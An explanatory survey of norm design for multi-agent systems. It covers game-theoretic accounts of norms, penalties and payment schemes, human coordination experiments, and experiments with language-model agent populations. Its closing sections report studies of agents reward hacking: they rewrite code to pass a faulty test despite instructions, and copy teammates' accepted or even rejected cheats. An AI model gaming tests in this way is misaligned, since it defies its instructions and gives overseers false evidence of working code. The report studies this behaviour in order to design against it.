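Both drivers follow the same rule, "go on green, stop on red", but the light shows them different colors. A driver with a green light expects the other to stop, so she gets 1 by going and 0.7 by stopping. A driver with a red light expects the other to go, so she gets 0.7 by stopping and 0 by going. Neither gains by disobeying. If both obey, they never crash, and each gets 0.85 on average.

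This is an example of a correlated equilibrium, a concept that the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A device draws a joint action *a* with probability μ(*a*), and each agent learns only her own part of it. The distribution μ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent *i*, every action *aᵢ* that the device may recommend to her and every alternative *bᵢ*,

Σ μ(*aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*) [*uᵢ*(*aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*) − *uᵢ*(*bᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*)] ≥ 0.

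Here *uᵢ* is agent *i*'s payoff, *a₋ᵢ* is the other agents' actions, and the sum runs over all possible combinations of those actions. Under this condition, an agent who knows her own recommendation and expects the others to follow theirs cannot gain on average by doing something else. The mediator's slips for the ten agents satisfy the condition if everyone wants both tasks done.

An agent can have a reason to comply without knowing what the device has recommended to the others. Many traffic lights briefly show red to both roads, so a driver with a red light knows only that the other road has green with some probability *r*. If she stops, she gets 0.7, and if she goes, she gets 1 − *r* on average, so she has a reason to obey as long as *r* is at least 0.3. If she can see that nobody is coming, as on an empty road at night, she gains 0.3 by running the red light.

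No such device can keep the prisoners silent. Confessing is worth 1 more than silence whatever the other prisoner does, so the sum is negative for any device that ever recommends silence.

### Norms as choreography

Gintis (2010) argues in *Social norms as choreography* that social norms work like the traffic light. He calls a norm a "choreographer", a device that implements a correlated equilibrium by assigning each agent an action. He prefers this account to treating norms as Nash equilibria, because it is usually implausible that rational agents have the knowledge they need to play a Nash equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium requires common priors, meaning that agents start from the same probabilities, and Gintis attributes these to a shared culture. *Homo Socialis* (2015) also bases its model of social norms on correlated equilibrium, which it presents as an expansion of Schelling's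 idea that people settle on options that stand out.

Gintis adds the assumption that people obey a norm when they lose nothing by obeying. This matters when an agent is indifferent. If stopping were worth 1, the same as going, a driver with a green light would have no reason to go based on payoffs alone. She would still go if she obeyed the norm whenever she lost nothing by doing so.

The incentive conditions do not explain why drivers pay attention to the light. They hold equally well for the norm "Go on red, stop on green", or for one that gives each road priority in alternate minutes by the town clock, because a driver does best to follow any of these norms if the other drivers follow it too. Gintis's appeal to culture may explain why people use one signal and not another, but culture is not part of the payoffs.

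In *Norms as Equilibria*, Lahno (2016) surveys theories that treat norms as devices for selecting an equilibrium, and considers Gintis's and Bicchieri's the most sophisticated. His objection is broader: a pure theory of rational choice seems unable, even in principle, to explain fully what makes norms normative or why they motivate people. For example, some drivers wait at a red light on an empty road and resent those who do not. Adding a taste for obedience to their payoffs would only restate the fact that they obey. The objection matters less to a designer who only wants to know whether agents would gain by breaking a proposed norm, since she can announce what the signal means.

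### Stable social laws

Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, considers agents who judge an action by its worst possible result. This suits a programmer whose clients pay according to how many tasks her robot can guarantee to complete. In a game with two agents, a social law leaves each a set of allowed actions. It is stable for a required payoff *t* if the following conditions hold for each agent while the other obeys:

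- she has an allowed action that guarantees her at least *t*;
- no forbidden action guarantees her more than her best allowed action;
- all her allowed actions guarantee her the same payoff.

Tennenholtz defines a convention as a law that leaves each agent exactly one action, and proves that some games have a stable law but no stable convention. In his example, two investors each choose among options A, B, C and D. Each earns 1 if both keep to A and B. The table shows one investor's payoffs, with 2 and 0 as illustrative figures for a high and a low return.

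| Her choice | Other investor chooses A | Other investor chooses B | Guaranteed if he may choose either |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0 |

An investor does better with D if a convention requires the other investor to choose A, and with C if it requires him to choose B. The law "Do not choose C or D" is stable because it leaves him free to choose A or B, so she doesn't know whether C or D would benefit her. Here each agent's freedom deters the other from breaking the law, although freedom usually makes a norm harder to design because every allowed combination has to succeed.

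The deterrent depends on the agents' caution. An investor who cares about her average return, and thinks the other investor is 60 per cent likely to choose A, expects 1.2 from D, so she breaks the law. Even for cautious agents, some games have no stable law. Tennenholtz gives an example with two actions, in which one agent always gains by matching the other's action, the second always gains by not matching, and no two payoffs are equal.

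### Choosing whether to comply

*Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) treats compliance as a move in a game. Each agent decides once, before the system starts, whether to comply with a proposed norm. It has a list of goals in order of increasing importance, and its utility is the position in this list of the most important goal that the system guarantees. Its payoff is the change in its utility when the norm restricts only the agents that chose to comply.

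A norm is individually rational if every agent is better off when all comply than she would be without the norm. It is a Nash implementation if no agent gains by ignoring it while all the others comply.

In their example, two agents want the same resource, and whoever holds it can keep it or hand it over. Without a norm, each reaches goal 4, which means she always has a chance of getting the resource later. If both follow a norm against keeping it, each reaches goal 6 and is certain to get it again and again. If only one complies, she stays at goal 4. The other reaches goal 7, because she is certain to get the resource and can then keep it forever. Each cell below gives agent 1's payoff and then agent 2's.

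| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 ignores the norm |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 complies** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 ignores the norm** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

The norm is individually rational, but it is not a Nash implementation, because each agent gains by ignoring it if the other complies. If one agent ignores the norm, the other gets the same payoff whether or not she complies, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. Every combination except full compliance is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

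Ågotnes and colleagues prove that a program can check in polynomial time whether a given norm is a Nash implementation. Deciding whether a system has any such norm is NP-complete, even with two agents.

Since the agents decide only once, neither can respond when the other breaks the norm. Agents who meet repeatedly can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes a hypothesis that norms of cooperation emerge in small, close-knit groups whose members keep dealing with each other. A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how this could work. Suppose that each round leads to another with probability δ, and the norm is "Stay silent until someone confesses, then always confess". If both comply, each gets 2 per round, or 2/(1 − δ) in total on average. A prisoner who confesses now gets 3, followed by 1 in every later round, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Complying is at least as good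 if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), that is, if δ ≥ 1/2.

The prisoners can therefore sustain the norm if the probability of another round is at least one half. They must also be able to see what happened in earlier rounds, so the state includes that history.

### Norms that spread by success

So far the designer has had to know the agents' payoffs or goals in advance. Morales and colleagues instead let a program learn the payoffs by watching simulated cars at a junction. When two cars collide, the program records the situation and distributes four norms for it among the cars: never give way, give way to the right, give way to the left, and always give way. It then measures how well each norm serves the cars that use it. If a norm has a share *s* of the cars, its next share is

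*s* + *s*(*f* − θ),

where *f* is the norm's fitness, based on the average payoff of cars that use it, and θ is the average fitness across all the cars. Norms with above-average fitness spread, as they would if drivers imitated those who did well.

For example, suppose half the cars never give way and the other half give way to the right. Their fitnesses are 0.25 and 0.6, and the average is 0.425. The share that never gives way falls from 50 to about 41 per cent in one step.

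A norm *n* is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly all agents use it, no agent can do better by using a different one. More precisely, an agent among users of *n* must do at least as well with *n* as with any alternative *n′*. If she does equally well with both, she must do better with *n* than with *n′* among users of *n′*.

Morales and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations. For situations where only one car had to stop, the cars settled on giving way to the right in 49 per cent of them and to the left in 51 per cent. Both norms are evolutionarily stable, and the one with more followers tends to take over. In another 100 simulations, the program kept introducing cars with different norms into a population that already shared a stable set, and the original set prevailed every time.

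The norms that emerged also depended on what stopping was worth to the cars. When it was worth 0, no better than a crash, the cars ended up never giving way, and their norms prevented no collisions. When it was worth 0.7 or 0.8, they learned a suitable norm for every situation involving two cars. When it was worth 1, the cars were indifferent between stopping and going safely, and they always gave way and stood still indefinitely. Gintis has to assume that people obey in this kind of case.

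This process favours norms that serve the agents' own goals, whether or not they serve the designer's. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot produce a norm against collisions if avoiding collisions is not one of the cars' goals, and they leave penalties for such cases to future work.

### Penalties and detection

A designer can make a violation physically impossible, as a barrier does at a level crossing, or she can penalise it. Suppose an agent gains *g* by breaking the norm, and the designer detects the violation with probability *d* and imposes a fine *F*. The agent has nothing to gain from breaking the norm if the expected fine, *dF*, is at least *g*. A prisoner gains 1 by confessing, so if the designer detects one violation in four, the fine must be at least 4.

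If the designer also fines complying agents by mistake, with probability *e*, complying lowers the expected fine from *dF* only to *eF*, so the fine must be at least *g*/(*d* − *e*). With *e* = 0.05, the prisoner's fine rises to 5. If the designer fines complying agents as often as violators, no fine is large enough.

The designer must also find out who broke the norm. Suppose agent 3 gains *g* by leaving task 2, and the designer sees only how many agents choose each task. If the split is nine to one, she can tell that someone disobeyed, but not who. She could fine all ten agents whenever the split is wrong. If agent 3 expects everyone else to comply, a fine of *g* is enough to deter agent 3 from leaving. But if agent 3 expects agent 7 to leave task 2, the split will be wrong whatever agent 3 does, so the fine gives agent 3 no reason to stay. The designer also can't tell from the head count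 whether agents 3 and 4 have swapped tasks, although a swap does no harm.

### Payments and honest reports

Instead of penalising violations, a designer can pay agents to comply. She then needs to know what complying costs them, and they may exaggerate.

*Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ågotnes, 2012) describes a related problem in which agents choose a norm together. Each agent declares her goals and what they are worth to her, and the group adopts the norm with the highest total declared value. If each agent had to pay the value she declared for the adopted norm, she could gain by hiding goals or misstating their worth. Under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, each agent instead pays the amount by which her declaration reduces the total value to the others. She then cannot gain by making a false declaration.

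In the lecture's example, the winning norm gives one agent a gain of 4 and the other a loss of 3. Without the first agent's declaration, the second would have avoided this loss, so the first pays 3 and keeps a net gain of 1. If the norm were worth only 2 to the first agent, she could still get it by exaggerating, but she would pay 3. The second agent pays nothing, but nobody compensates her for her loss, so the scheme gives her no reason to accept the norm, even though it gives her a reason to be honest.

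Wu and colleagues design an auction in which the designer pays the agents, and no agent can expect to lose by taking part. Each agent reports what it costs her to give up an action, and the designer knows only how likely different costs are. For each forbidden action, the designer replaces the reported cost *x* with a higher "virtual cost",

*x* + *H*(*x*)/*h*(*x*),

where *h* is the probability density of the agent's cost and *H*(*x*) is the probability that the cost is at most *x*. She then chooses the norm with the greatest value after subtracting all the virtual costs. The extra term reflects the fact that she must pay agents more than their true costs to keep their reports honest.

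In one example, two agents share a storage device, and writing to it at the same time causes an error. Agent 1 loses 10 for each action it gives up, and agent 2 loses 15. A norm that forbids each agent to write while the other has control is worth 90 to the designer and costs the agents 25. If she paid them exactly that, her profit would be 65. A stricter norm also requires whichever agent has control to write immediately, which gives up control. It is worth 106 to her but costs the agents 50, so her profit would be only 56.

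The same example shows how the payments work. Suppose the designer considers only the eight norms that Wu and colleagues list, and knows only that each cost is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 20. The virtual cost is then twice the reported cost. If both agents report honestly, the first norm has a net value of 90 − 20 − 30 = 40, the highest of the eight, and having no restrictions is worth 32. The designer chooses this norm whenever agent 1 reports a cost between 6.5 and 14, and she pays agent 1 the upper limit, 14. The table shows what agent 1 would get from other reports if agent 2 is honest.

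| Agent 1's reported cost | Actions she gives up | Payment | True cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 6.5 | 3 | 27 | 30 | −3 |
| 6.5 to 14 | 1 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| above 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agent 1 cannot do better than reporting her true cost of 10. If she reports a lower cost, she may have to give up more actions than the payment covers, and if she reports more than 14, she loses the deal. By the same calculation, agent 2 receives 19. The designer pays a total of 33 and keeps 57, which is 8 less than she would have kept if she had known the costs.

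The auction gives agents a reason to accept the norm, but not necessarily to follow it. Once agent 1 has been paid 14, she could still save 10 by taking the forbidden action. This cannot happen in Wu and colleagues' model, which deletes forbidden actions. If agents can still take those actions, the designer has to withhold the payment from violators, which requires detecting them, just as a fine would.

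### What the designer has to know

The approaches require different information about the agents.

| Approach | What the designer must know in advance | What she must observe later |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | that drivers prefer going safely to stopping, and stopping to a crash | nothing |
| Stable social law | how each agent ranks the outcomes, and that she judges actions by their worst result | nothing |
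| Normative system game | each agent's goals, in order | nothing |
| Evolutionarily stable norm | how to recognise a conflict and score an outcome | how the agents interact and with what results |
| Penalty | the most that an agent could gain by a violation, and how reliable detection is | who broke the norm |
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment | what the agents can do, but not their goals | the agents' declarations |
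| Auction | the probabilities of different costs, and what each norm is worth to her | the agents' reports, and whether they comply |

The traffic light depends only on the order of drivers' preferences because, when exactly one road has green, any value between 0 and 1 for stopping satisfies the incentive conditions. Drivers can therefore differ widely in how much they dislike waiting and still all have a reason to obey. A fine, by contrast, has to be large enough to deter the agent who would gain the most from changing tasks. If the designer underestimates that gain for even one of the ten agents, that agent may change tasks, and one of the two tasks then fails.

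## What experiments with people and AI agents show

Even when no agent gains by breaking a norm that the others follow, some agents may still break it because they misread it or doubt that the others will follow it. Payoffs alone do not determine how often this happens, so experimenters have measured it by giving coordination problems to students, online volunteers and language models.

### Does common knowledge help people coordinate?

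Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, paired people as a butcher and a baker in a market. Each could work alone for a certain profit or work with the partner, the butcher making hot dogs and the baker making buns. Working together paid more, but only if both chose it. The researchers varied what a player knew about this opportunity:

- she knew about it, but not whether her partner did;
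- she knew that her partner knew too;
- she also knew that her partner knew that she knew;
- a loudspeaker announced it to both, which made it common knowledge.

Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* reports on four experiments with 1,033 people. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), about 15 per cent of players tried to work together when they had only private knowledge, about 50 per cent with shared knowledge, and about 85 per cent with common knowledge.

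In the stag hunt, cooperating is the better choice if the other hunter is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. With those payoffs, a player who guessed these cooperation rates correctly would cooperate after the loudspeaker announcement but not after a private message. Yet half the players with shared knowledge took the risk, whereas the ideal reasoners in Rubinstein's email game do not take it at any finite level of shared knowledge. This fits Lederman's view that people do not have common knowledge of each other's rationality.

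An 85 per cent cooperation rate is high for a pair but low for a larger group in which everyone must cooperate. If each person cooperates 85 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two people both cooperate about 72 per cent of the time. Ten people who must all do their part, as in the two-task example, succeed only about 20 per cent of the time.

The experiment also does not show why the loudspeaker works. A public announcement might prompt people to act without thinking about what others know, much as corals release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) raise this possibility in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* and test whether people infer long chains of knowledge from public events.

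Participants read short stories and judged what the characters believed. In one version of a story, two neighbours, Edward and Sally, see a car crash together. In another, Sally's roommate tells her about the crash and says that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't know that Sally knows. When the neighbours saw the crash together, participants were on average 88 per cent confident that the characters knew about it, 76 per cent confident in beliefs with two levels of "she knows that he knows", and 73 per cent confident in beliefs with six levels. One would expect a steeper fall if participants had worked through each level separately.

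De Freitas and colleagues also asked about a belief with 18 levels, which nobody can follow. Participants chose between a commentator who thought the characters were justified in holding it, one who thought they were not, and one who thought it was impossible to know. The first commentator was chosen by 63 per cent after the public crash and by 23 per cent after the one-sided version. The 23 per cent were mistaken, because Edward did not know that Sally had heard. Someone who makes this mistake about her own situation may follow a norm that nobody else follows, because she believes it is common knowledge. But the participants only judged fictional characters, so the study does not establish that people reason this way when they have to coordinate with others.

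### A private message that worked better than an announcement

Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012), in *You Better Play 7*, obtained a result that fits less well with Lewis. Ninety students in Rome played 13 rounds in pairs, with a new random partner each time. Each player picked a whole number from 1 to 7. A player who picked *x* when the lower of the two numbers was *m* earned

6 + *m* − (*x* − *m*).

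Both players earn 13 if both pick 7, and both earn 7 if both pick 1. Going one number higher gains a player 1 if her partner goes at least as high and loses her 1 otherwise, so she should go higher if she thinks her partner is more than 50% likely to go at least that high.

After three rounds, most of the students received advice to pick 7. The experimenters varied only how they gave it.

| How students received the advice | Students | Pairings in which both picked 7, rounds 4 to 13 |
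|---|---|---|
| No advice | 16 | 13.8% |
| On their own screen | 30 | 27.3% |
| On their own screen, and each partner sent it to the other and confirmed reading it | 26 | 52% |
| An experimenter read it aloud | 18 | 28.8% |

Reading the advice aloud created common knowledge, but it worked no better than showing it privately on a screen and much worse than the exchange of messages. One reason may be that the students exchanged messages before every round, while the experimenter read the advice only once. In the fourth round, immediately after the announcement, 80 per cent of the students who exchanged messages picked 7, compared with 60 per cent of those who heard the advice. The groups had 26 and 18 students, so chance could explain a difference of that size.

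In the private condition, students saw the advice only on their own screens, but Devetag and colleagues conclude that they assumed the others had received the same information. Before the fourth round, the students forecast the average number that everyone in the room would pick. Those without advice forecast 4.6, and those in the private condition forecast 5.5. People in a laboratory, all looking at similar screens, can easily guess that others have the same information, but agents who receive a norm from different programmers may have less reason to assume this.

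The announcement seems to matter more in larger groups. Devetag and colleagues describe an experiment by Chaudhuri and others in which players received advice from earlier players. The groups reached the best outcome only when someone read the advice aloud. When everyone received the same advice on paper, and knew that everyone had, they reached the worst one. Small doubts do more harm in a large group because one low number reduces everyone's payoff. With the payoffs above, a member of a group of nine should go higher only if she sees at least a 50 per cent chance that all eight others will. If they choose independently, each must be about 92 per cent likely to do so.

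But even then, an announcement may not be enough. In a later experiment with groups of five whose members changed every round, advice did not produce the best outcome, whether it was given on paper or read aloud. Only a larger, publicly announced bonus did. People can know that everyone has heard the advice and still doubt that the others will follow it.

### Doubt about what the norm means

The incentive conditions for a correlated equilibrium don't depend on what the signal looks like. Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016), in *Coordination via correlation*, tested whether the signal's wording nonetheless affects how people respond to it.

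In one experiment, 214 students in Hong Kong played a game in which two players each choose X or Y. If both choose X, one player earns 9 and the other 3. If both choose Y, the earnings are reversed, and if they choose differently, both earn nothing. For some students, a computer randomly picked "X" or "Y" before each of the 60 rounds and announced it to both players. For others, it picked "@" or "#" instead, and the rest heard no announcement. The experimenters never suggested in the instructions that the announcements were useful.

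| Announcement | Matching choices, changing partners | Same, last ten rounds | Matching choices, fixed partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 91% | 99% | 86% |
| @ or # | 58% | 67% | 91% |
| none | 55% | 60% | 87% |

When students changed partners every round, a signal that named the actions nearly solved the coordination problem. A meaningless symbol did little better than no signal, and the difference was not statistically significant. The incentives were the same with both kinds of signal, so the gap between them comes from doubt about what the symbols meant. The students had to agree on the meanings themselves, which was another coordination problem.

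Some groups did agree on what the symbols meant. Students played within groups of six, and one group with meaningless symbols matched in all of the last ten rounds. But Duffy and colleagues found that different groups attached different meanings to the symbols. If one group reads "@" as X and another reads it as Y, a player from each can follow the announcement and still fail every time they meet, because they follow different norms. More obedience or higher stakes would not help them, because each already expects to succeed.

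Fixed partners hardly needed the announcements, because they could use their shared history to coordinate instead. Many took turns, choosing X in one round and Y in the next, which gives both the same average earnings as following the computer. Even without fixed partners or announcements, one group of six settled on a convention, though a less equal one. Its members matched in 84 per cent of their encounters, always on X, so players in one role earned three times as much as those in the other whenever they matched.

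### Doubt about whether the others will follow it

Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, removed the doubt about meaning by privately telling each player what to do. Their game resembles two cars meeting at a junction. If one player is bold and the other cautious, the bold one gets 48 and the cautious one 9. If both are cautious, each gets 39, and if both are bold, each gets 3. The recommendation was bold for the first player and cautious for the second with probability 0.375, the reverse with probability 0.375, and cautious for both with probability 0.25.

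A player who hears "be bold" knows that the other has heard "be cautious", so she gets 48 by obeying and 39 by disobeying. A player who hears "be cautious" is less sure. The other player has heard "be bold" with probability 0.375/0.625 = 0.6. If the other obeys, caution gives her an average of

0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 39 = 21,

and boldness gives her

0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 48 = 21.

Her expected payoff is the same whether she obeys or not, so a small doubt about the other player can be enough to make her disobey. Suppose the other player does the opposite of one recommendation in five, whether it is to be bold or cautious. The chance that the other player is bold then falls from 0.6 to 0.56. Her expected payoff is now 22.2 from caution and 22.8 from boldness, so she does better to disobey.

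*Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) reports that players in the main condition followed roughly 80 per cent of recommendations. By the calculation above, that much disobedience is enough to make "be cautious" bad advice. Players who doubt that the others will follow recommendations therefore disobey their own, and this disobedience can justify the doubt.

Cason and Sharma checked this explanation by replacing the partner with a robot that always followed its recommendations, and people then followed theirs. To rule out that people did so only because they feel no envy or sympathy towards a robot, Cason and Sharma ran another condition in which a human received the robot's earnings. People still followed their recommendations. Their earlier reluctance therefore came from uncertainty about what a human partner would do. Following "be cautious" still only breaks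 even on average when the partner is this robot, so the players' obedience also fits Gintis's assumption that people follow a norm when they lose nothing by doing so.

An agent may also doubt that others will follow a norm because the norm looks unattractive. Duffy and Feltovich tested four sets of recommendations in a similar game with smaller payoffs. If only one player is bold, that player gets 9 and the other gets 3. If both are cautious, each gets 7, and if both are bold, each gets 0. Without recommendations, players who choose at random in the equilibrium proportions average 5.4.

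| What the players are told to do | Average payoff if both obey | Can a player gain by disobeying alone? | How readily people obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bold, either way, or both cautious, one third each | 6.33 | no | more |
| One bold, half the time each way | 6 | no | more |
| One bold, 40% each way; both bold, 20% | 4.8 | no | less |
| Both cautious, 80%; one bold, 10% each way | 6.8 | yes | less |

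The last row matches the theory's prediction. A player told to be cautious gets 6.6 on average by obeying and 8 by being bold, so that player has a reason to disobey, even though both players would benefit if both obeyed. The third row is harder for the theory to explain. As in the first two rows, no player gains by disobeying if the other obeys, yet people obeyed less readily. Obeying leaves both players worse off than having no recommendations, so each may reasonably wonder whether the other will obey.

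The incentive conditions identify norms that could sustain themselves, but a designer needs more than these conditions to predict which of those norms people will follow. Players did not completely follow any set of recommendations, so a norm with resilience 0, such as the one that sends exactly two of ten agents to task 2, would often fail with players like these.

### Language models that settle on a convention

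In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied whether a convention can arise among agents who know almost nothing about each other, which the experiments above did not test. They used groups of 24 copies of a language model. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters as a name. They gained 100 points if their picks matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw the results of its last five encounters. The instructions described a game between two players and did not mention a wider population.

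All four models tested reached a state in which every agent gave the same name. Three did so within 15 rounds, and groups of 200 agents also succeeded. The agents did not know that the population existed, so they cannot have had common knowledge of a convention in it. This supports Binmore's claim that a convention can arise and persist without common knowledge. The result does not contradict those supporters of Lewis who say that common knowledge is what makes following a convention reasonable, because the experiment measures the agents' choices and not their reasons.

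The agents also had an easier problem than the ten agents with two tasks. They only had to match, and every successful pair brought the group closer to agreement. Pairwise matching doesn't help a group that needs exactly two agents on task 2. Earlier tests by Yuan and colleagues and by Sinishaw and colleagues showed that copies of a model have much more trouble when they must choose differently from one another.

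Ashery and colleagues found that testing an agent alone could not predict the group's convention. Given only the letters Q and M and no history, Llama 3.1 agents picked each about half the time, but all 40 populations of these agents settled on M. The cause is a bias that appears in the third encounter. An agent that has played M against Q and then Q against M, failing both times, next picks M with probability 0.85. When the letters in that history are swapped, it picks Q with probability only 0.45. This bias affects enough encounters to bring the whole group to M.

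*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction between agents can strengthen a model's individual bias, override it or create a new one, depending on the number of agents. Above a certain size, the outcome becomes nearly deterministic. If a designer lets agents find their own convention, a trial with ten agents may therefore not predict what a thousand will do.

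### How many committed agents can overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other name. The table shows how many were needed to switch the whole population to that name. The "favoured" name is the one the model's populations tended to settle on by themselves.

| Model | Population | Needed to overturn the favoured name | Needed to overturn the other name |
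|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 | 11 |

An agent that knew how many others used each name would switch only if more than half used the other name, because both names bring the same points for success and the same points for failure. Most of the minorities in the table are smaller than half. They can succeed because the agents see only their last few encounters, three for Llama 3 and five for the other models. If a fifth of an agent's possible partners are committed, at least three of its last five partners will have been committed about 6 per cent of the time. The agent may then reasonably infer that the convention has changed. If it switches, it gives its next partners a reason to switch too.

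The thresholds vary so much between models that no single number describes how robust a convention is. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and each population consisted of copies of one model, so the thresholds may not hold for newer models or mixed groups. Thresholds in those groups probably still depend on memory and on the particular convention.

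More recent work also gives little reason to expect larger groups to be safer. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly an agent's opinion follows the majority in groups of 20 to 500, using three models, including GPT-5 mini. The majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly in larger groups, while the agents' own bias towards one opinion tended to shrink.

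### Violations that spread

In the naming game, an agent who abandons the convention is still trying to match its partner. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents who break an explicit rule to pass a test. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them copies of the model gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent had to write a program that solved a given problem. One of the tests contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, for example by making the program return the wrong answer for that input. Every agent was instructed not to cheat, and to stop and report the issue if it could not complete the task. An agent could always follow these instructions, but it would then fail the test.

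When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round, each marked "accepted" or "rejected". A submission was accepted if it passed the tests, including the faulty one. Of the agents who saw only honest work in the record, 4 per cent cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those who saw an accepted cheat.

Agents in live teams choose what to put in the record, so Vaid also planted records that differed in only one respect. In one comparison, 96 per cent of agents copied a cheat marked as accepted. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68 per cent still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them also cheated.

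Cheating seems to spread for two reasons. First, an agent that sees a cheat accepted concludes that the system tolerates cheating, regardless of the instructions. In Bicchieri's terms, a teammate's cheat changes what the agent expects others to do, and the "accepted" label changes what it thinks others approve of. Second, a cheat in the record gives a working method to an agent that has not found one, which would explain why even rejected cheats spread. If so, punishing a violation in public may teach some agents how to cheat, even if it deters others.

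The timing of a warning made a large difference. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20 per cent of agents copied a cheat when it was unlabelled, and 82 per cent did when the record marked it as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheaters after three rounds was 12 per cent.

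Some agents cheated even without a planted cheater. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test. Cheating also did not last in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Since each agent could do its own problem alone, the experiments concern willingness to comply, not the difficulty of coordinating several agents' actions. Yuan and colleagues' agents, by contrast, shared a goal, and they nearly always succeeded once each worked out a division of the targets and took its own part. A written norm can thus work very well when agents only need to know their parts, but badly when complying means failing a test that others have passed.

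### What spreading does to a norm's resilience

A norm's resilience, the number of violators it can tolerate, has to be at least the number of agents who eventually break it, but the designer may be thinking only of those who break it first.

Under the norm that assigns 85 of 100 agents to task 1 and 15 to task 2, task 1 succeeds despite any five violators. Suppose the agents repeat the task daily and each can see what six others did the day before. If one agent breaks the norm and all six observers copy it, there are seven violators, and task 1 may fail. The norm's resilience of 5 then doesn't guarantee success even if only one agent breaks the norm at first. If each observer copies with probability 0.44, there are 3.6 violators on average after one day, and the observers of the new violators may copy them too.

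More generally, suppose each violator leads *r* others to break the norm on average, and those others do the same. If *r* is below 1 and the group is large, *k* initial violators lead to an average total of

*k* + *kr* + *kr*² + … = *k*/(1 − *r*).

With *r* = 0.5, two initial violators become four on average, and three become six, which is more than the norm can tolerate. With *r* = 0.8, one initial violator becomes five on average. The actual total will sometimes be higher than these averages. If *r* is 1 or more, violations can keep spreading until few agents remain to copy them.

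Agents who copy each other also all violate the norm in the same direction, whereas independent mistakes partly cancel out because some agents wrongly leave task 1 while others wrongly join it. If the designer knows the direction, she can choose a norm that tolerates more violations of that kind. For example, the norm that assigns 89 agents to task 1 has a resilience of only 1, but if agents are tempted only to leave task 1, it tolerates nine violators, compared with five under the norm that assigns 85.

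She could also stop agents from seeing each other's violations, but reserves who fill gaps on task 2 need to know how many agents are already there. It may be enough to show them the head count without showing who disobeyed or how, although they would still learn from a clearly wrong count that someone had disobeyed.

Another option is to use agents that do not copy cheats, and to choose a norm under which they form a sufficient coalition. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test in every one. But its true violation rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent, and at that rate ten such agents would all comply only two times in three. The result may also depend on the setting. Vaid cites another 2026 experiment, by Hu and others, in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than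 GPT-5.5 did. A designer would therefore have to test the agents on the task they will share, and let them see each other's work during the test.
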